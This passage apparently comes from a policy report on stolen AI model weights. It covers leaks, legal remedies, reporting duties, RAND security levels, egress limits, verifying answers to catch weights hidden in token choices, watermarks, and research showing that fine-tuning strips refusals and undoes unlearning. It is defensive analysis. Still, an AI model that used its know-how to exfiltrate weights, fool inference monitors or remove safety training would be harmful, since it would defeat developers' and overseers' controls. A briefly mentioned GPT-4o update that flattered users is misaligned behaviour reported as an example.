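LLaMA also shows how quickly a hardware barrier can fall. When it leaked, the researcher Stella Biderman told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on its use, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. That was true of the original files, but volunteers had good reason to shrink them. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone soon ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory, presumably by rounding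 the weights. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop.

### Whom would a shortage of hardware stop?

A criminal group could rent one server for a month for less than many ransomware gangs demand from a single victim. A cloud company can check who its customers are, but it generally can't see which model they are running, and the group could pay through a front company or use somebody else's account. In the worst LLMjacking cases, one day's fraudulent charges would have covered the rent on all 32 accelerators for over a month. Identity checks may still be worthwhile because they create records for investigators. They would be more effective against a group that wanted to serve thousands of buyers, since it would need many servers and would be easier to notice.

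An established company can easily get the hardware, so its main restraint is the law. If it openly sold access to a stolen model, it would invite comparisons with the original and possibly a lawsuit. But it could instead keep the copy on its own machines and train its own model on the copy's answers. Denying it computing power would mean cutting off an otherwise legitimate customer on suspicion alone.

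The number of chips a government has limits how many copies of the model it can run at once. With 10,000 H200s, it could run about 300 copies of the example model, each handling many conversations at the same time. That may be too few to serve a whole economy, but plenty for a team looking for flaws in another country's software. US export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, although in December 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Even strict controls could not prevent a large state from assembling the four servers needed to run one copy, so they help mainly against uses that need thousands of copies.

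### Copyright notices and hosting sites

Meta's main public response to the LLaMA leak was to ask websites to remove the files. On March 20, 2023, it sent GitHub a copyright notice (Meta, 2023) about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. Meta alleged that most of the other users' copies of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also complained to Hugging Face, where an employee, osanseviero, posted one complaint publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment.

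Anlatan had taken the same approach with NovelAI. In a notice that GitHub published on November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the stolen files, along with 23 copies of that repository. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The repository's name referred to a version for graphics cards with little memory, so people were adapting the stolen model for ordinary computers while Anlatan was still trying to get links to it removed.

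According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, these notices can target only material that copyright protects, and American courts have not settled whether that includes model weights. US copyright requires a human author, but weights come out of an automatic training process. GitHub does not decide the question. It removes the material if the notice meets the formal requirements, and if the user files a counter-notice, it restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. A user could therefore force a developer to either give up or defend its copyright claim before a judge.

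Copies of LLaMA did not disappear. An unofficial Hugging Face page, *llama-7b*, which offers the smallest version, recorded 193,615 downloads in one month in early 2025. A copy of the page from June 2026, more than three years after Meta's notices, shows 189,033 downloads a month. The page has a notice that only people granted access by Meta should use the files, and no information about whether they came from the leak. Many of the downloads are probably automated. But the files are about 13 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick, so removing the page now would achieve little.

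Larger models are harder to share, which gives hosting sites more influence, but not enough to contain a leak. The 3.6-terabyte example would take a little over three days to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and people could share it by torrent without any hosting site.

Source code is much smaller than model weights. The OECD summary reports that in March 2026 a packaging error at Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool. At 40 characters a line, that is 20 megabytes, small enough to email. Anthropic would have a stronger copyright claim over code its engineers wrote than a developer has over weights. However, a takedown notice can't remove what competitors have already learned from reading the code, and copyright does not stop anyone from writing a different program that does the same job. The exposed code did not include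 the model, so anyone using it still needed Claude or another model.

As with the leaked video keys, legal threats mainly restrained people who wanted to stay within the law. Researchers at Stanford University trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions, then withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that scrupulous researchers would respect Meta's terms while people with bad intentions used the leaked copy.

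### Prosecution

Prosecutors can treat model weights as a trade secret, so they do not have to settle whether copyright covers them. US law allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account, though the files did not include model weights.

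Ding began copying in 2022, and prosecutors charged him in 2024. A prosecution that takes this long may discourage other employees but comes too late to contain a copy. Investigators have a better chance of containing it if they seize a thief's computers before he has sent the files to anyone. Meta and Mistral are not known to have taken legal action against the leakers of LLaMA and miqu. Mistral knew which customer the leaker worked for and seems to have decided that an old model was not worth legal action.

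### Deterrence between states

American courts can't reach a foreign intelligence service, so governments would have to discourage it by other means. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked specialists in industry, government and civil society to rank projects for protecting AI systems. A US strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective projects, presumably because several government departments would have to agree on it.

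The researchers recommend a detailed and largely secret internal policy, along with a short public statement that theft of model weights would bring consequences such as economic sanctions. They note that the United States has not said how it would respond, so a foreign government may reasonably expect to face few consequences for trying. But a public commitment that is too specific could force the United States into an escalation it does not want, and would also reveal which assets are most worth stealing.

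According to Gekker and colleagues, American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but they find it harder to prove this publicly without revealing their sources. Stolen weights make the problem worse because the thief can use them in private for years. If the thief is a government that never publishes or sells the model, investigators have little to find.

A 2015 agreement between the United States and China suggests that deterrence can have some effect. After the United States threatened sanctions, the two countries promised not to steal business secrets through hacking. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Model weights are also a more tempting target than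 most business secrets, because a government may want them for military or intelligence work.

Deterrence is mainly a way to prevent theft, but it might also limit the damage afterwards. A government that has stolen a model has its own reasons to keep it from rivals and criminals, and the threat of sanctions could strengthen those reasons.

### Do governments have any options after a theft?

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined a foreign government stealing a very powerful model from an American company, probably with an insider's help. They concluded that the federal government then "has few options", because nobody can take the weights back and a solution might require an agreement among everyone who holds them. They therefore wanted governments to focus on preventing theft, for example by ordering a security lockdown of the data centre or disrupting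 the attacker's computers first.

The leaks so far support them on the narrow point, since nobody has recalled a model after it spread. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of LLaMA and what it would change (US Senate, 2023), but they had no way to retrieve the files. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* reports that they recognised such models "will always be available to bad actors" once released. However, none of the leaked models was dangerous enough for a government to seriously try to contain it, so we can learn little from these cases about what a determined government could do.

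What can be done about leaked weights depends largely on how many people have a copy. After LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent, there was nobody to negotiate with. In the case Wasil and colleagues describe, there is a single holder in a known location, so other governments can threaten it, bargain with it or try to sabotage its computers. None of these options is reliable, but all of them are available until the files become public.

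Governments can also act against particular uses of a stolen model without finding the copy. If the model is good at breaking into software, they can help the owners of important systems fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, they can tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. How much this achieves depends partly on how soon other models reach the same level. Wasil and colleagues are therefore right about the copies but too pessimistic about the harm. They also recommend response plans, regular drills and a staffed emergency hotline, which would be worth having for this scenario too.

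### Duties to report a theft

None of this can start until the government knows about the theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government who had the weights and how the weights were protected, as Wasil and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main duties now come from two US states and the European Union, and they apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

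| Rule | Who has to report | Which weight thefts count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, from January 2027 | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
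| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Serious security breaches, including the copying of weights out of the company | 5 days after becoming aware |

Suppose a developer covered by all three finds on June 1, 2027 that a thief has copied its best model, and nobody has been hurt. Under the EU code, it should report the theft by June 6. In California and New York, the theft alone would not require a report, but the theft together with other evidence of a catastrophic risk might. If the developer learns on August 1, at least two months after the theft, that someone has used the copy to injure people, it must tell New York by August 4 and California by August 16, or within a day if more people are in imminent danger.

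The state laws are therefore poorly suited to the period when a warning could do the most good. Requiring an injury spares the authorities reports of minor incidents, but thefts of a leading model's complete weights would be rare enough to report every time. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm, but the amendments brought the act closer to California's.

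US securities rules fill part of the gap. A company listed on an American stock exchange must generally tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a leading model would very probably qualify. However, privately owned developers have no such duty, and a public notice to investors is a poor way to alert a security agency.

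The EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Whether or not they sign the code, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the EU's AI Act, which sets no number of days. Companies that follow the code also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer can therefore repair its own security and close the case while copies of its weights are still circulating.

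## Which weight-security measures help before, during and after a theft?

A developer can do little about a stolen copy, so most proposals for protecting weights work before or during the theft. Some keep a thief from reaching a copy he could read, others slow the copying, and only a few help afterwards.

### Five levels of security

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from a 2024 study for which RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password or bribing an employee to picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Attackers have already used most of them against real targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

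RAND also sorted attackers into five categories by their resources, and the experts estimated how likely each category was to succeed with each method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for ordinary hackers may never have considered them. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each category of attacker, with each level including all the measures of the levels below it.

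| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, records of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a security review by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
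| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. For example, a company can guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a copy someone made for an experiment and forgot about.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A level is therefore a better guide to which attacks a company has prepared for than to whether it would withstand them.

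### What developers have promised

In May 2025 Anthropic described its new ASL-3 protections, which included limits on how much data could leave its servers and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. They were meant to stop non-state attackers, except insiders with standing access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 was less demanding in that respect.

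Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that the company now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if competitors match them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The company does plan to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to research unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. It had begun two such research projects by April 2026,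 according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument is reasonable for pausing but weaker for security, because a developer that loses its weights gives its lead to the thief.

Other developers have made similar plans. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended controls in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It too presented this as advice for the whole field. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security for more dangerous models but uses its own list of controls instead of RAND's levels.

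Outsiders can't easily check a developer's security level. Gekker and colleagues note that auditors and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with frameworks such as RAND's. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, but this was an informed guess. Until auditors have agreed methods and enough access, outsiders must rely largely on what developers report.

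### Fewer people and fewer copies

The simplest precaution is to reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly, on an isolated network. Up to 100 others could run their own programs on the weights through a system that limits the amount of output. These limits would also reduce the risk from outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can.

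Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less if most staff can do their jobs without reading the weights. A customer service team needs only the model's answers, and a researcher who is adjusting a model can often send in data and receive results through a program that security staff have checked. But many tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings need full access, so a company would have to replace these tools or confine them to an isolated room.

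These restrictions help until someone obtains a readable copy. They would have done little for Mistral, because its customer had permission to hold the model that leaked.

### When a stolen file is worthless

A thief who steals the entire file gets only scrambled data if the developer encrypted the weights and kept the key somewhere else. Modern systems commonly use 256-bit keys, which have far too many possible values for anyone to try them all, unlike the 40-bit keys on DVDs.

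The developer can do something close to rotation here by re-encrypting its own copy of the weights under a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. The stolen file then stays unreadable even if the thief later breaks into the server that stores the keys, provided the thief never had the old key and no forgotten backup of it survives. At SL5, RAND would rule out any alternative way of retrieving a lost key, so a developer could also lock itself out.

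A model can't normally run while its weights are encrypted. Calculating directly on encrypted numbers is possible, as with the encrypted face templates described earlier, but it is far too slow for a large language model, so a chip has to hold the decrypted weights at some point.

Confidential computing is meant to keep decrypted weights in as small a part of the machine as possible. The processor has a protected area that other software, including the operating system, can't read. Before the weights arrive, the chip sends a signed message proving that it is genuine and is running approved software, a step called attestation. A separate key server checks the message and releases the decryption key in a form that only this chip can use. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, so an administrator who copies the disk or the machine's ordinary memory gets only encrypted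 data. This could also let a developer run its model on a cloud company's hardware without trusting the company's staff.

Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all identified confidential computing as important for their most capable models. But most models still run without it, and it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026).

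Nvidia's current protected mode controls which software may read the accelerator's main memory, but the weights are stored there unencrypted because decrypting them for each use would be too slow. Someone with physical access to the hardware might be able to read them. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around that memory so that someone who copied its raw contents would struggle to reassemble them. They present this as a way to make theft harder, and it does not protect against someone who controls the server's software.

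*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies further weaknesses. The isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current systems can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

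### A sealed box for the weights

A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model. The module described by Gekker and colleagues could carry out only the operations needed to answer requests, whereas ordinary accelerators can run almost any program, including one that copies their memory. It would have one memory area for the weights and another for questions and answers, joined by fixed circuits with no path for moving the weights out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected, and the device could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

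Such a device would be simpler than a normal server, which depends on dozens of components that might each contain a flaw. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended. Nobody has built one for a leading model. Leading firms estimate that developing casings that resist tampering by a state would alone take between 18 months and four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the proposal eighth for importance but did not place it among their ten most cost-effective projects.

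The module would only answer questions, so the copies developers use to train and study models would need other protection. It would not prevent distillation either, since competitors could still collect the model's answers. Attackers have often extracted keys from disc players and consoles, so the module would also be much safer in a guarded data centre than on a customer's premises.

### Slowing the copy down

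A thief who has got past all of this and can read the weights on a server still has to get them out. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the servers, makes this slow because the files are very large. If the weights take up 3.6 terabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave, copying everything takes 360 days.

A limit on outgoing data is most reliable in hardware, because an intruder who controls the server's software may be able to switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated enclaves with a physical cap, which works even if nobody notices the theft. Staff would carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives.

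Delay is much more valuable if somebody notices the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the following formula. If the defender has a chance p of detecting the thief on any one day, the chance of detecting him within T days is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. The paper also finds that a thief can shorten the transfer considerably by compressing the weights first. RAND advises defenders to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size. The table applies the formula and the effect of compression to the example, with a 1 percent chance of detection each day.

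| Daily limit | Time to copy 3.6 terabytes | Chance of detection | Time to copy a tenth of that | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 36 days | 30 percent | Under 4 days | 4 percent |
| 10 gigabytes | 360 days | 97 percent | 36 days | 30 percent |
| 1 gigabyte | Almost 10 years | Practically certain | 360 days | 97 percent |

Monitoring matters as much as the cap. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent, as Brown and colleagues assumed, a thief who needs 360 days still has a 70 percent chance of finishing undetected.

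The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Each view may be right for some systems. A research cluster, for example, has little reason to send out large amounts of data. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of about a gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but fifty people working together would need only 20 months, so the number of accounts needs a limit too.

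A popular chatbot is harder to restrict. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million users who each receive about ten pages of text a day. That is 30 kilobytes per person but 3 terabytes in total, almost as much as the weights. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would serve about 330,000 of these users. One generated image can take up as much data as 50 days of a user's text. A developer can reduce the traffic by producing images and speech on separate servers, so that the machines with the language model's weights send out only text, but it still can't set the cap below what its customers need.

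### Checking the model's answers

A thief who controls one of these servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, which an egress limit allows through. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check for this by running the model again.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 50 percent, "dog" 30 percent and "fish" 20 percent. The server draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "cat" if it is below 0.5, "dog" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "fish" if it is higher. The draw comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat it. If the draw is 0.62, the server should write "dog". A compromised server might write "fish" instead, using its choice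 of words as a code.

In the proposed system, a separate machine records every question, answer and seed. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of these records, recalculates the probabilities with a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether each token is the one the seed should have produced. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can check all the tokens of a finished text at once.

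The two calculations don't always agree, even if neither server has been tampered with, because computers round numbers and accelerators may add them in a different order depending on how busy they are. One server might put the boundary between "cat" and "dog" at 0.4999 and another at 0.5001. If the draw falls between those figures, the checker has to accept either word, and a thief can use the choice to send one bit of data without being caught.

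Such openings were rare in the experiments, where only about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way. If each of those allowed two choices, a thief could send an average of 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would carry 17 bits, so the check would cut what he could send to roughly a thousandth. The measured result was somewhat weaker, partly because real checks must accept some legitimate tokens that look unusual. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could carry, so a theft that would take one day without the check would take more than 200 days.

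This works well alongside an egress limit. On the 3-terabyte-a-day chatbot, 0.5 percent of the traffic is 15 gigabytes, so a thief who controlled and collected every answer would still need at least 240 days to copy the 3.6-terabyte example. If an egress limit also capped traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take nearly 200 years, or about 20 if the thief needed only a tenth as much data.

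The evidence comes from tests of four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. These conditions are very different from those of a leading commercial service. Many such services speed up their models by having a smaller one draft several tokens in advance, and the tests did not cover this. An attacker might also find questions that produce more uncertain tokens than usual. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, since it is below 1 percent in the paper's abstract but 0.01 percent in its introduction. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

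The method also requires that the thief cannot alter the records, tamper with the verification server or predict which answers it will check. It covers only data hidden in answers, so it does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive. Developers may still find it worth running because it also detects faults that make a model behave incorrectly.

### Weights that keep changing

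If a theft takes months, the defender can try to make parts of the weights stolen at different times incompatible with each other. Buck Shlegeris, an AI security researcher, suggested a moving-target defence in 2023 in which the server regularly changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour.

A server can change some of a model's weights without changing the model's output, because parts of the model depend only on the product of two sets of numbers. As a simple example, suppose the numbers are 6 and 2 on Monday, with a product of 12. On Tuesday the server halves the first and doubles the second, giving 3 and 4, and the product is still 12. A thief who copied the 6 on Monday and the 4 on Tuesday gets 24, so his copy doesn't work.

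Real models use grids of numbers called matrices. In a language model, a component called attention determines how much each word should affect the interpretation of the others. It uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and the result depends on the product W_QᵀW_K, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The server picks a matrix O that has an inverse, O⁻¹, which cancels O when the two are multiplied. It then replaces W_K with OW_K and W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. The new product, W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K, equals W_QᵀW_K, so the model gives the same answers even though both matrices have changed.

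Brown and colleagues tested the idea and found that an attacker can undo the change. This was easy for a single layer of a small model, but rebuilding a whole model this way appeared much harder. The defence may therefore add to a thief's work, but a developer shouldn't count on it to make the pieces useless. It also has no effect on a thief who copies all the weights between changes.

### Tracing a copy after the theft

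Once the thief has a complete, readable copy of the weights, none of the measures above can affect it, but a forensic watermark can help establish where it came from. Before putting a copy on a server, the developer makes tiny changes to some of the numbers to encode a hidden message, such as the name of the data centre and the date. Each server's copy carries a different message, so if one turns up on the internet, the developer can read the message and learn which copy leaked.

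In January 2026 Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that holds 128 bits, enough to record a precise time and location. It took 0.1 seconds to compute on a single accelerator. They spread the message across randomly chosen weights and used an error-correcting code, as some fingerprint systems do. They then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as someone might to adapt a stolen copy. This damaged less than 3 percent of the hidden bits, and they could still recover the whole message.

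These results are encouraging for a measure that needs so few resources, but they cover only one layer of one model and a modest amount of extra training. The researchers did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it, which a capable thief would probably make, or blending the model with others, as hobbyists did with NovelAI's stolen picture generator.

Even a perfect watermark can only identify which copy was stolen, not who took it. Investigators can use it to narrow their search to a particular server and week, where access records may show whose account the thief used. The developer can then close that route and check what else the intruder reached. The watermark may also help to show in court that a rival's model is a stolen copy, and it could deter employees who know that their copy is marked. But tracing a copy doesn't stop anyone from using it, and the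 developer needs the weights themselves to read the watermark. It therefore can't check a model that a foreign government keeps on its own computers or that a company offers only through an API.

### Is SL5 worth the cost?

The measures that might stop a leading state are also the most expensive and disruptive. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is designed to withstand an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would require the weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the internet, in buildings designed around the rules for handling top-secret intelligence. Two people would have to be present in sensitive areas, and only software that had passed tests and carried an approved signature could run near the weights.

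The strongest objection is that a company working this way would fall behind its competitors. Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Under the draft, anything above the egress limit would travel between sites on physical drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out such training. An isolated network also can't serve the public. RAND concluded that developers would need more research to offer a model to customers while meeting SL5.

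One reply is that few models would need this protection. Less dangerous ones could stay outside the enclaves, and many researchers could work through restricted programs without reading the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research. It may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so losing the public service would cost it less.

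Their main reply is that companies don't have to decide yet. The draft is meant to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of choosing to. It focuses on preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. This answers the objection about speed well, because most of the disruption would begin only if a company switched. It is less convincing on cost, because the buildings and chips are expensive and a company might pay for them and never use them.

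Money may not be enough either, because private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is achievable without government help. Waiting to switch is also risky, because a state that wants the weights may already be inside the network when the company decides. At 10 gigabytes a day, it could copy half of the 3.6-terabyte example in six months.

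## Can a model be built so that a stolen copy does less harm?

How a developer trains a model partly determines what a thief can do with a stolen copy. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or train it so that it lacks the knowledge to answer them. Both properties are in the weights, so the stolen copy has them too, though the thief can try to undo them with further training.

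### Safeguards the thief leaves behind

When a customer sends a question to a commercial model, the developer's servers check the account. Filters may then screen the question for dangerous requests and check the answer before the customer sees it. Staff can also look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes for open-weight models, none of these controls applies to someone who runs the weights directly. A developer could supply filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off.

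The developer also can no longer correct a mistake. In April 2025, after outside tests found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it doesn't control the copies.

Researchers can rarely study stolen models, so nearly all the evidence on which safeguards survive comes from open-weight models. The comparison is close because a thief can do anything to stolen weights that the public can do to open ones. A stolen closed model may even be less well protected, because a developer that relies on filters outside the model has less reason to build safeguards into the weights.

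### How little it takes to remove refusals

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A much shorter stage then teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This second stage mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place, so a little more training can reverse the change.

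*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful questions with answers was enough to undermine a model's safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general ability. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, including five with extra defences. A larger model was not safe either, since one with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on 64 examples.

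Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken them by accident. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight text models and shared the results. A thief able to run a large stolen model would therefore have little trouble removing its refusals.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

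A thief who removes a model's refusals gains less if the model doesn't know the answer. The surest way to remove knowledge is to retrain the model from scratch without the relevant material, but that costs about as much as the first training. Approximate unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. Developers can also use it to remove one person's data, but this section is about hazardous subjects.

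One common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), changes the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that text on the hazardous subject produces a list close to a random one, while text on other subjects produces nearly the same list as before. The later layers then receive unusable numbers when someone asks about the hazardous subject. But the facts may still be in the weights, because RMU only disrupts the model's access to them.

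Retraining tests suggest that the unlearning method RMU is easy to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The model's score fell from 70.5 percent to 31.2 percent, where guessing would score 25, while its score on other subjects fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The model was then retrained in up to 26 different ways, and its average score on the biology questions rose to 64.9 percent, recovering 86 percent of the loss.

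Retraining can restore removed knowledge that isn't in the retraining data, so the model must have kept that knowledge rather than learned it again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts and asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites their recovery rates of more than 88 percent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that as few as 10 examples on unrelated subjects restored most of an RMU-treated model's ability in hazardous biology.

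*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that retraining can undo unlearning because unlearning mostly alters the largest patterns of variation in a model's internal numbers, which are the easiest to restore. Changes to smaller patterns tend to survive retraining, so the paper proposes a method that alters those too. Unlearning can also train a model to respond badly to words from the removed material, so that it gives worse answers to harmless questions containing them.

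### Training a model to resist retraining

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method meant to make such changes harder to undo. TAR starts with a model whose hazardous knowledge has already been suppressed, then repeatedly simulates a thief trying to restore it. In each round, it copies the model, retrains the copy for up to 64 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and measures how much hazardous knowledge comes back. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will regain less, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

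The choice of what to reward was crucial. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the simulated thief's prediction errors as large as possible. The model learned to make those errors enormous in the first few retraining steps, but the thief then recovered quickly. TAR instead rewards the model when the retrained copy spreads its predictions widely across possible next tokens, and this uncertainty eventually held for all 64 steps.

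The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The scores after retraining are averages over the attacks.

| Test | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | 70.5 | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| The same after retraining | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 |
| Other subjects | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 47.8 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| The same after retraining | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 |
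| Other subjects | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| The same after retraining | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 |
| Other subjects | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered scores on other subjects by 7 to 13 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a product.

Later tests were less favourable. The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described safeguards that withstood thousands of steps of retraining, but the conference version reduced this to hundreds. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and warned against relying on them too heavily. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had released with trained refusals. It scored about 18 percent on a hard test of general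 ability, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The defence lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by only 0.12.

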